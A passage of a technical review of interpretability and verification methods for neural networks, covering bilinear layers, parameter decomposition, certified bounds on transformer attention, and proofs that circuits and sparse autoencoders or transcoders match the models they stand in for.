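The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the share of weights in the sparse models that have such a description, which matches neither column. The share also varies by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions. The order of the four models stayed the same in every variation, so the advantage of sparse models is better supported than any single percentage. All these figures exclude weights that are exactly zero.

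Weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the sparse code model fires on numbers, and its nine input weights respond separately to one-, two- and three-digit numbers and to other cases. Context matters for weights too. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could use the eight tokens before it as well scored 0.83.

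A description that passes the test specifies when a weight matters on average, not what the weight does. Finding such a description requires running the model on a lot of text.

### Bilinear layers

An ordinary MLP interrupts the multiplication of matrices with an activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer that multiplies two linear results instead:

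$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),\qquad y=P\,g(x).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the $a$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, written as column vectors, then entry $a$ of $g(x)$ is $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$. The output along any chosen direction $u$ is therefore

$$u\cdot y=x^TQx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_a (P^Tu)_a\,\bigl(w_av_a^T+v_aw_a^T\bigr).$$

Since $Q$ is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, and

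$$u\cdot y=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

This identity holds exactly for every input. Each eigenvector is a pattern, and its eigenvalue determines how strongly and in which direction a match with that pattern changes the output.

In two dimensions, take one neuron with $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, so the output is $x_1x_2$. Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)^2-\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)^2.$$

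The eigenvalues are ½ and −½. For the input $(1,0)$, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For $(1,1)$, only the positive term remains and the output is 1. The neuron works like a logical AND when each input is 0 or 1.

The formula also gives sound bounds on the output. For inputs of length $r$, the output lies between $\lambda_{\min}r^2$ and $\lambda_{\max}r^2$, and some input of that length reaches each limit. Ignoring every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value changes the output by at most $\varepsilon r^2$. Normalisation usually fixes or limits the length of a layer's input, so $r$ can be known in advance. Pearce and colleagues suggest bounds like these but don't work them out. The bounds would hold for every input to the layer, although the inputs that occur in practice may produce outputs in only part of the range.

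Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on networks with one bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large. The top patterns for "5" detected its upper horizontal stroke and its lower curve. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar top patterns, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, the patterns included stray pixels near the edge of the image, a visible sign of overfitting.

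They also worked on a problem from an interpretability contest, in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles a secret picture of a "1" or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had used the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector showed the secret picture.

Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to predict errors. They calculated a faint mask from the patterns for a digit, without running the network, that could be added to any image. These masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed the network's answers towards the intended digit.

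In language models, choosing the direction $u$ is harder. The output vocabulary supplies good directions for a shallow network, but in a deep one Pearce and colleagues use features from sparse autoencoders, which need data. In a six-layer model of children's stories, one feature promotes positive words such as "good" when a negation like "not" coincides with an expectation of negative words. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the AND example. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example for its clarity, but across three models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features when those features were active.

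The formula is exact for only one layer at a time. Feeding one bilinear layer into another gives a polynomial of degree four, adding a third gives degree eight, and attention still uses a softmax. Language models with bilinear layers performed nearly as well as models with the usual gated layers, reaching the same loss with equal training time and a marginally worse loss with equal data.

### Splitting trained weights into pieces

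Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and looks for a better way to divide its weights. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^T+\Delta.$$

The vector $v_c$ is the direction a piece responds to, and $u_c$ is the direction it writes. Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method favors sums in which only a few pieces are necessary on any one input.

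*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network estimates the importance of each piece at each token on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are partly or fully switched off in any combination, including combinations chosen adversarially to disrupt the predictions. One reply to Drori proposed the same kind of test for pruned circuits.

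About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. Many pieces have a clear meaning. One piece of a query matrix responds to forms of "to be", and one piece of a key matrix responds to the "there" and "it" in phrases like "there is". Most query and key pieces have weight in several attention heads.

The decomposition is less complete than these examples suggest. With all the pieces active, the loss is 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the important pieces, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. The KL divergence from the original predictions also grows as the adversary searches longer, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but these results mean that the unimportant pieces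 can't be treated as provably irrelevant.

The pieces come from the weights, but deciding which ones matter requires data, because the importance network is trained on text. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that this is unavoidable, since the weights alone don't determine which of many possible pieces the model uses. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. For Gemma-2-2B, they had a language model pick out which of five examples didn't belong to a piece. It was right 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% with pieces from Goodfire's method, which is no better than guessing.

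## Certified claims about attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2

A sound reading of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small would need a proven limit on how far its attention scores can differ from the token table. Verifiers for transformers compute limits on attention, but usually only for inputs close to one particular text.

### Why attention is hard to bound

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers by extending linear bounds to attention. An MLP's matrix multiplications multiply an uncertain input by fixed weights, but an attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers.

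Suppose that one entry $q$ of the query and the matching entry $k$ of the key both lie between 0 and 2. A linear bound on $qk$ is a plane over this square, and Shi and colleagues' rule gives $qk\le 2q$. At $q=2$ and $k=0$, this plane allows 4 although the product is 0. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, add the mirror-image plane $qk\le 2k$. The smaller of the two is a better bound than either, but it has a crease, and carrying both planes through every later step would take exponentially more time. They therefore write the smaller one as $2q-\mathrm{relu}(2q-2k)$ and apply the usual linear bounds for a ReLU, which gives

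$$qk\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\,2q+\lambda\,2k,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

A program can search for the best $\lambda$, as with the slopes in CROWN. For example, if $k$ always equals $2-q$, the true maximum of $qk$ is 1. Shi and colleagues' plane ($\lambda=0$) gives an upper bound of 4, while $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives 2.

The softmax then couples all the positions, since tokens compete for attention. If the score of token $j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, its attention weight is at least

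$$\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j}+\sum_{k\ne j}e^{u_k}},$$

and swapping every $l$ and $u$ gives the upper limit.

LayerNorm divides by a standard deviation, so its output bounds become extremely wide when the input bounds allow that standard deviation to be near zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain interval bounds after LayerNorm were about $10^{15}$ wide in BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. Shi and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing the division from the models they verified.

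Zhang and colleagues instead use a property of the normalised vector. Before the learned constants, its $d$ entries sum to 0 and their squares sum to at most $d$. If one entry is $z$, the others sum to $-z$, so their squares sum to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. Therefore

$$z^2+\frac{z^2}{d-1}\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |z|\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

This limit is about 11 for BERT-tiny and 28 for GPT-2 small, however uncertain the input is. In a tiny two-layer transformer whose inputs could each shift by 0.1, adding the LayerNorm constraint cut the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 8.3.

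Depth makes all of this worse. Shi and colleagues measured how far the embedding of one word in a restaurant or shop review could move before their proof that the model's verdict stays the same broke down. These are averages over ten reviews:

| Layers | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
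| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The models' actual sensitivity to word changes barely depends on depth, so most of the decline comes from the bounds. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues adapted zonotopes to attention in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). Their method certified radii 28 times larger on average than those from the best earlier method.

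### Weights that sum to one

Bounding each attention weight separately leaves out the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens, whose weights $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. To prove that token 1 always gets more attention than token 2, we must show that the maximum of $s_2-s_1$ is negative. Treating the intervals as independent gives a maximum of $0.5-0.5=0$, so the proof fails.

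But tokens 1 and 2 can't both have a weight of 0.5, because that would leave nothing for token 3, whose weight must be at least 0.2. The three lower limits sum to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The difference is then −0.2, which certifies token 1.

The example is extreme because the sum-to-one constraint leaves no freedom. With wider intervals, the constraint may not help. Suppose the exponentiated scores lie between 4 and 4.5 for token 1 and between 0.5 and 3.5 for tokens 2 and 3. Token 1 always gets the largest weight, since 4 is more than 3.5. Yet the interval rule gives token 1 a weight of at least $4/11$, or 36%, and token 2 a weight of at most $3.5/8$, or 44%. These weights leave 20% for token 3, which its own interval allows, so the constraint doesn't exclude them. The actual softmax can't produce them together, because token 1 gets 36% only if token 3's exponentiated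 score is 3.5, and token 2 gets 44% only if that score is 0.5.

### The exact optimum over score intervals

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid this inconsistency by going from the score intervals to the quantity of interest in one step. With $y_j=e^{s_j}$ for the exponentiated score of token $j$, they find the exact minimum of

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j\,y_j}{\sum_j y_j}$$

when each $y_j$ can lie anywhere in its own interval. For the lead of token 1 over token 2, the coefficients are $c=(1,-1,0)$. In a whole network, $c_j$ is a lower limit on what token $j$ would contribute to the final answer if it had all the attention.

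The minimum lies at a corner of the box, where every score is at one end of its interval. If we hold all the scores but one fixed, the expression becomes $(c_iy_i+A)/(y_i+D)$, which moves in only one direction as $y_i$ grows, like the ratio in the proof for the maximum-finding transformers. We can therefore move each score to one end of its interval without raising the result.

A box for $K$ tokens has $2^K$ corners, but only $K+1$ of them need checking. Let $\rho$ be the minimum. Tokens with $c_j$ below $\rho$ pull the average down, so they should weigh as much as possible, and tokens with $c_j$ above $\rho$ as little as possible. Once the tokens are in order of $c_j$, the only open question is where to switch from upper to lower limits. In the example the order is token 2, token 3, token 1:

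| Tokens at their upper limit | Lead of token 1 over token 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.05 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | 0.09 |

Token 1 is therefore always ahead, by at least 0.045 before rounding.

No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can prove a tighter bound, because some scores in the box produce this minimum. Tightening it requires information that the intervals discard. All the scores for one position share a query, so they tend to move together. A token's score and its value depend on the same input, and may not reach their worst cases at the same time. The worst cases for different query positions may also require different inputs.

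Rezazadeh and Davoodi added their solver to a CROWN verifier and tested it on small image classifiers and attention blocks. The table gives the share of cases certified:

| Test | Permitted change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | – | – | 77.8% |
| Two digits, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | – | – | 92.5% |
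| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | – | – | 12.9% |
| Clothing images, attention and MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | – | – | 14.0% |
| Attention block, width 16 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Attention block, width 32 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Residual attention block | 0.03 | 31.3% | 41.0% | – | 33.7% |

Branch and bound often reached its ten-minute limit per case, while the new method took less than a tenth of a second on the attention blocks. The new method did worse than α-CROWN on the residual block, where α-CROWN can tune its slopes across the whole network. In the clothing test, the verifier used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-Softmax bounds for each comparison. All the models have a single block and no LayerNorm, and the reported certificates ignore floating-point rounding.

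### Keeping the products exact

Zhang and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes instead of planes for the score. In the earlier example with $k=2-q$, an ordinary zonotope can represent $q=1+\alpha$ and $k=1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a shared unknown between −1 and 1, but it can't represent their product, $1-\alpha^2$. A polynomial zonotope keeps the $\alpha^2$ term, so it gives the true range of 0 to 1, while intervals give 0 to 4. A constrained polynomial zonotope also stores equations that the unknowns must satisfy, such as attention weights summing to 1.

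They use this representation to certify three kinds of claim about a head:

- **Top token.** The same token gets the most attention throughout the neighbourhood. The token with the highest score also has the highest weight, so the method subtracts the top token's score from each rival's and shows that the difference stays negative. It needs no softmax bound.
- **Attention mass.** Some chosen tokens together get at least a set share of the attention. Their guaranteed share is the sum of their lower limits or 1 minus the sum of all the other tokens' upper limits, whichever is larger.
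- **Spread.** The entropy $-\sum_j s_j\log s_j$ stays within a proven range. It is low when a head focuses on one token and high when it attends evenly.

For the top-token claim, the method bounds a polynomial by taking the worst case of each term separately. In the first layer, the coefficients of the product terms come from the entries of $W_Q^TW_K$, the matrix at the core of the QK circuit. Multiplying the two matrices first lets positive and negative contributions cancel across the head's 64 dimensions. CROWN bounds each dimension's product separately and loses those cancellations. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, with changes of up to 0.001 per coordinate, CROWN certified 43.5% of cases, interval bounds computed from the multiplied matrix certified 52.3%, and polynomial zonotopes certified 70.2%. Attacks failed to change the top token in 72.7% of cases, so 70.2% is close to the best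 possible.

### Two heads with the same label

In their study of indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues had labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tested the heads at the second occurrence. The radius is the most that any coordinate of any token's vector may change:

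| Head | Expected attention on the unaltered prompt | Top token certified, radius 0.0005 | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 (not labelled) | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

Head 0.1 already behaved differently on 24 of the unaltered prompts, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the gap between the two labelled heads as invisible to inspection of single inputs is too strong. But results on the unaltered prompts alone would not have predicted the size of the gap, because head 0.6 did slightly worse on them than head 0.1, yet its top token was certifiably stable far more often.

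The label for head 0.1 may still be right, because a failed certificate doesn't prove that the attention changes, and a head whose attention changes may still be useful. In a two-head toy model that had to find a marked token, Zhang and colleagues found that the head with the steadier attention was dispensable. They trained the model 20 times and removed one head each time. Accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% when they chose the head by certificate and 78.5% when they chose it by the size of its gradients.

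Results for the three claims can also differ within a single head. On 30 prompts that ended with a repeat of their first token, at a radius of 0.002, head 0.10 kept its top token in 73% of cases and its attention mass in all of them, but never passed the test for spread.

The figures for mass and entropy need caution, however. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, at a radius of 0.005, Zhang and colleagues report a mass certificate for 85.4% of cases, but attacks left the mass above the threshold in only 44.8%. No attack can break a soundly certified case, so the first number should never exceed the second. The certified entropy ranges are also narrower than the ranges that attacks reached (0.229 against 0.269). Either some of these certificates are false or the two procedures tested different things, although Zhang and colleagues present the higher mass rate as a strength. The top-token rates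 for this layer do not conflict in this way.

### How small the neighbourhoods are

In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, the two closest token embeddings differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore 3% to 7% of the smallest possible token swap, and 1% to 2% of the distance from a typical token to its nearest neighbour, which is 0.106. A certificate of this size covers tiny continuous changes to the original sentence's vectors, but no other sentence. Making such changes requires access to the model's internals, so someone typing a prompt could not make them.

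Zhang and colleagues made no such comparison for GPT-2, so it is unclear how large 0.0005 is for the duplicate-token heads. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before its first attention layer. The theorem allows for LayerNorm between the perturbed embeddings and the scores, but Zhang and colleagues describe the GPT-2 experiment as certifying attention after LayerNorm. If they applied the perturbation after LayerNorm, the certificates cover changes to the normalised vectors, not to the embeddings.

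Zhang and colleagues also built larger sets, which contain five paraphrases of a sentence and the mixtures between them and are up to 3,500 times wider than the small neighbourhoods. In BERT-tiny's first layer, one head kept its top token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the sentence, and the other in 0% to 57%. Bonaert and colleagues' certificates cover far more real text, since they allow every word in a long sequence to be replaced by any of its synonyms, but they apply only to the model's final answer and not to what a particular head does.

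### The sampled error term beyond the first layer

In later layers, the attention scores are no longer simple polynomials in the input. Passing polynomial zonotopes through successive layers is sound, but the over-approximation grows so quickly that this method certified no cases for the second layer of GPT-2 small.

Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers at once by a linear function around the actual input, using the Jacobian, the matrix of the layers' derivatives. If $f_i$ is one output of those layers and $\epsilon$ is the radius, the approximation error is at most

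$$\epsilon\,\max_z\,\bigl\|\nabla f_i(z)-\nabla f_i(x_0)\bigr\|_1,$$

where $z$ ranges over the whole neighbourhood of the input $x_0$. This bound is sound, but they have no practical way to compute the maximum. They evaluate the derivatives at 30 points, take the largest difference, add a small correction and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. With this estimate, the method gave the following results for the top-token claim:

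| Attention layer | Radius | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer (one text) | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The certificates that rely on 30 samples are not sound by the usual definition, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound. The largest of 30 samples can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, and for GPT-2 small the samples come from a space of 6,144 dimensions. Multiplying by 2 makes an error less likely but does not rule it out.

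Their experiments show the concern is real. When they certified GPT-2's next-token prediction with a similar sampled estimate and a factor of 1.5, attacks overturned two of the certificates. After raising the factor to 2, they found no contradictions in 450 checks of final outputs, 300 of them on BERT-tiny, but these checks include the cases that led them to choose the new factor. In the last layer of a four-layer toy model, they report certificates for 85% of 40 cases, but only 80% of the 40 survived attack. If both figures describe the same cases, at least two certificates are false.

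They defend the estimate by comparing it with a fully analytical bound on the same error, calculated by multiplying limits on how much each layer can stretch its input. In the toy model, this bound is always far larger than the sampled value, which they take as evidence that the sampled value is safe. However, the true error could still be larger than the sampled value while staying below the analytical bound.

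Restoring soundness would require using the analytical bound itself, which is about 75 to 2,000 times larger. At a radius of 0.005, it allows an error of 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. The toy model's vectors have only eight entries, and LayerNorm keeps each entry within about 2.6 of zero before the learned scaling, so an error bound of 125 is vacuous.

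## Proving that a circuit or a replacement network agrees with the model

Many readings describe a simplified replacement for the model, such as a circuit pruned from it or a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP. Such a reading may be wrong about the original model. For example, many of Drori's pruned circuits followed a rule that the original model didn't rely on.

A sound claim about a stand-in (a circuit or replacement network) carries over to the model if the two provably differ by a small enough amount. Suppose that on some set of inputs, the stand-in provably puts "Obama" ahead of "Smith" by 1 to 7 logits, and each of the model's logits is provably within $\delta$ of the stand-in's. The model's lead is then between $1-2\delta$ and $7+2\delta$. If $\delta=0.4$, the lead is at least 0.2, so "Obama" also beats "Smith" in the model on all these inputs. If $\delta=2$, the lower bound is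 $-3$, so the proof doesn't settle which name is ahead.

### Running the circuit and the model side by side

Hadad and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for circuits in vision networks. Their circuit $C$ is a subset of the network's components, such as neurons or convolutional filters, and every component outside it has a fixed value. Let $f_G(z)$ be the whole network's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ the circuit's output when the removed components have the values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust on a set $Z$, with tolerance $\delta$, if

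$$\bigl\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\bigr\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z.$$

In the experiments, $Z$ consists of small boxes around a few images.

Verifiers analyze a single network, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. They call this a siamese encoding. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two halves' outputs.

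Bounding the model and the circuit together, as one network with a shared input, can give a tighter limit on their difference than bounding each separately. Suppose the model computes $3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+0.1\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and the circuit keeps only the first term. Separate bounds of 0 to 3.1 for the model and 0 to 3 for the circuit prove only that the outputs differ by at most 3.1. In the combined network, linear bounds express both outputs in terms of the same $x_1$, so the two copies of $3x_1$ cancel, leaving the true maximum difference of 0.1.

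### Values for the removed parts

Researchers often set removed components to zero or to an average, but the network may never produce those values itself. The second guarantee from Hadad and colleagues, patching robustness, instead uses the values the removed components would have if the model ran on some other input $z$ from $Z$. The circuit itself runs on a fixed image $x$, and its output must stay within $\delta$ of $f_G(x)$ for every such $z$.

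The encoding again has two halves, but each now has its own input. One half runs the whole model on $z$, and connections copy the removed components' values from that half into the circuit. All the copied values come from a single input, so the test is milder than one that gives each removed component its own worst value. Hadad and colleagues add a third copy of the network to certify both kinds of robustness at once.

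### What counts as a minimal circuit

The whole network trivially agrees with itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network of six components. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines its components with XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 exactly when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

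Equal components cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
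| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The whole network is only quasi-minimal, because $v_1$ is necessary but $v_6$ is not. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. In the circuit $v_1,v_2,v_3$, removing any one component changes the output, yet $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together without changing it.

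The last two examples share no components. Someone who found $v_2$ and $v_4$ would have a faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts, but would still miss the simplest explanation of the output.

A common way to find a circuit is to go through the components once, removing each one if the rest still agree with the model without it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this gives a subset-minimal circuit if agreement is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Agreement isn't monotonic in the XOR network, since $v_1$ is faithful alone but not together with $v_2$.

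They also prove that circuits are monotonic if the test requires both kinds of robustness, the patching set includes the input set, and any values that components can take separately can also occur together. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, if one neuron outputs $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and another $\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, each can be positive, but they can't both be positive on the same input.

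With monotonicity, one can also prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks agreement. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit. A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower limit on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 images of handwritten digits, and some of the circuits from the one-pass search matched this limit.

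### Certified circuits in vision networks

In the main experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched from the last layer to the first and removed a component only when α,β-CROWN proved that the remaining circuit stayed within the tolerance. The baseline used the same search but checked only the original images, three per circuit. Afterwards the verifier tested the baseline's circuits on the boxes around those images:

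| Network | Components | Size from sampling | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size with proof | Time, sampling | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

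The circuits found with proofs are all robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but take roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find. The sampling search is a weak baseline because it does not test circuits on altered images. A search that also tested them on adversarial examples would probably have kept more of the necessary components, in far less time than a proof takes.

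For the three classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the correct class's logit: 2 logits for digits and CIFAR-10, and 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can stay within this tolerance and still choose a different class from the model. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. Those circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the proven ones.

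The circuits also get larger as the boxes get larger. In the table, each pixel of a digit can change by up to 0.01. When the limit was 0.05, the proven circuits kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they barely simplified the network.

Without a proof, circuits often lacked patching robustness too. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of circuits found by setting removed parts to zero had it, as did 33% to 63% of those found by setting them to their average values. These figures leave out checks that ran out of time, including 31% of those for CIFAR-10. With proofs, the CIFAR-10 search took about 90 minutes per circuit and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. For digits, the proven circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons versus 20.0), presumably because nearby images give the removed neurons more normal values than zero does.

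Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, rebuilt a language model of GPT-2's size so that a solver could check its circuits. A three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks passed on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, but a circuit for choosing the type of closing bracket was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads.

### The difference between a layer and its replacement

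A replacement network stands in for part of a model without pruning it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders with a paired construction like the one for circuits. If $h$ is the vector entering an MLP and $T$ is the transcoder, the verifier bounds every entry of the difference network

$$D(h)=\mathrm{MLP}(h)-T(h).$$

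A sparse autoencoder $S$ should reproduce its input $h$, so the difference is $h-S(h)$. The replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the layer on a set of vectors if no entry of the difference exceeds $\delta$ in absolute value for any vector in the set.

The main obstacle is the replacement's width. GPT-2 small has 768 residual stream dimensions, but the transcoder and the autoencoder each have 24,576 features per layer. Fortunately, all these features sit in a single nonlinear step between two matrices, $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$. For a box of input vectors, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input. The verifier then approximates each feature's activation function by a line and bounds the error. If the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the slopes of these lines, the linear part of the transcoder collapses to

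$$M_T=W_{dec}\,\Lambda\,W_{enc},$$

which is only 768 by 768. The MLP has a matching approximation with matrix $M_{MLP}$, so

$$D(h)\in(M_{MLP}-M_T)\,h+I,$$

where the box $I$ holds the constants and all the approximation errors. Subtracting the matrices before bounding lets the behaviour that the two share cancel. On a laptop, the median time for one sentence and one layer was about 1.4 minutes.

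In GPT-2, the proven error of the autoencoder at layer 1 was typically below 1, which is about how much the residual stream changed between the inputs tested. The proven error grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders, which have to approximate a computation rather than reconstruct their input. Attacks also found larger errors in later layers, so the growth isn't just due to looseness in the proofs.

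Other models gave looser bounds. The autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, so the verifier has to allow for uncertainty about which ones those are. At layer 1, with one word replaced by a synonym, the median error found by attacks was 0.055 and the median proven limit was 0.225. With the whole sentence reworded, the median error rose to 0.187 and the median proven limit to 1.935, and for 131,037 of the features the verifier could no longer determine whether they would be kept.

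### How paraphrases change the top features

People who interpret a replacement network usually look at which features are most active. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable that list is using sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence, they picked a word with many senses and reworded the text before it. They recorded the model's vector at the chosen word in every version and took the smallest box that contained these vectors. Then they searched the box for the point that changed the 20 most active features the most.

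The overlap between two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either list. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. GPT-2's transcoders kept an overlap of at least 0.70, and the worst layers in the other models ranged from 0.37 to 0.62. Rewording the whole sentence lowered the overlap in the worst layers to between 0.05 and 0.38.

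These figures overstate what a synonym does, because the worst point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. It may combine the first coordinate of one paraphrase with the second coordinate of another. In Ladner and Althoff's opening example, the four biological features disappeared from the top eight at a point that an attack found inside the box, not at the vector for the sentence with "somebody". The example therefore doesn't show, as it seems to, that replacing "someone" with "somebody" hides that "culture" refers to growing a biological sample.

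A stable list of active features also isn't enough, because a replacement network in which the same features were always active would have a perfect overlap whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore want both a stable list and a small proven error.

### Training a replacement to be easier to verify

A replacement network can be trained for tighter bounds, as in certified training of image classifiers. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the proven error by about 90%, and the average number of active features on the original sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9.

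The remaining bound is large, with a median of 50.5, and it exceeds 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. By comparison, each input coordinate in the median box is at most 0.69 from the box's centre. An error limit of 50 in any coordinate is too loose to show that most readings of the autoencoder also hold for the model.

When every box had the same size, the benefit depended on that size:

| Permitted change per coordinate | Median proven error, original | Median proven error, after training |
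|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

At the smallest size, training almost tripled the proven error. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the autoencoder trades some accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness, which isn't worthwhile when the inputs hardly change.

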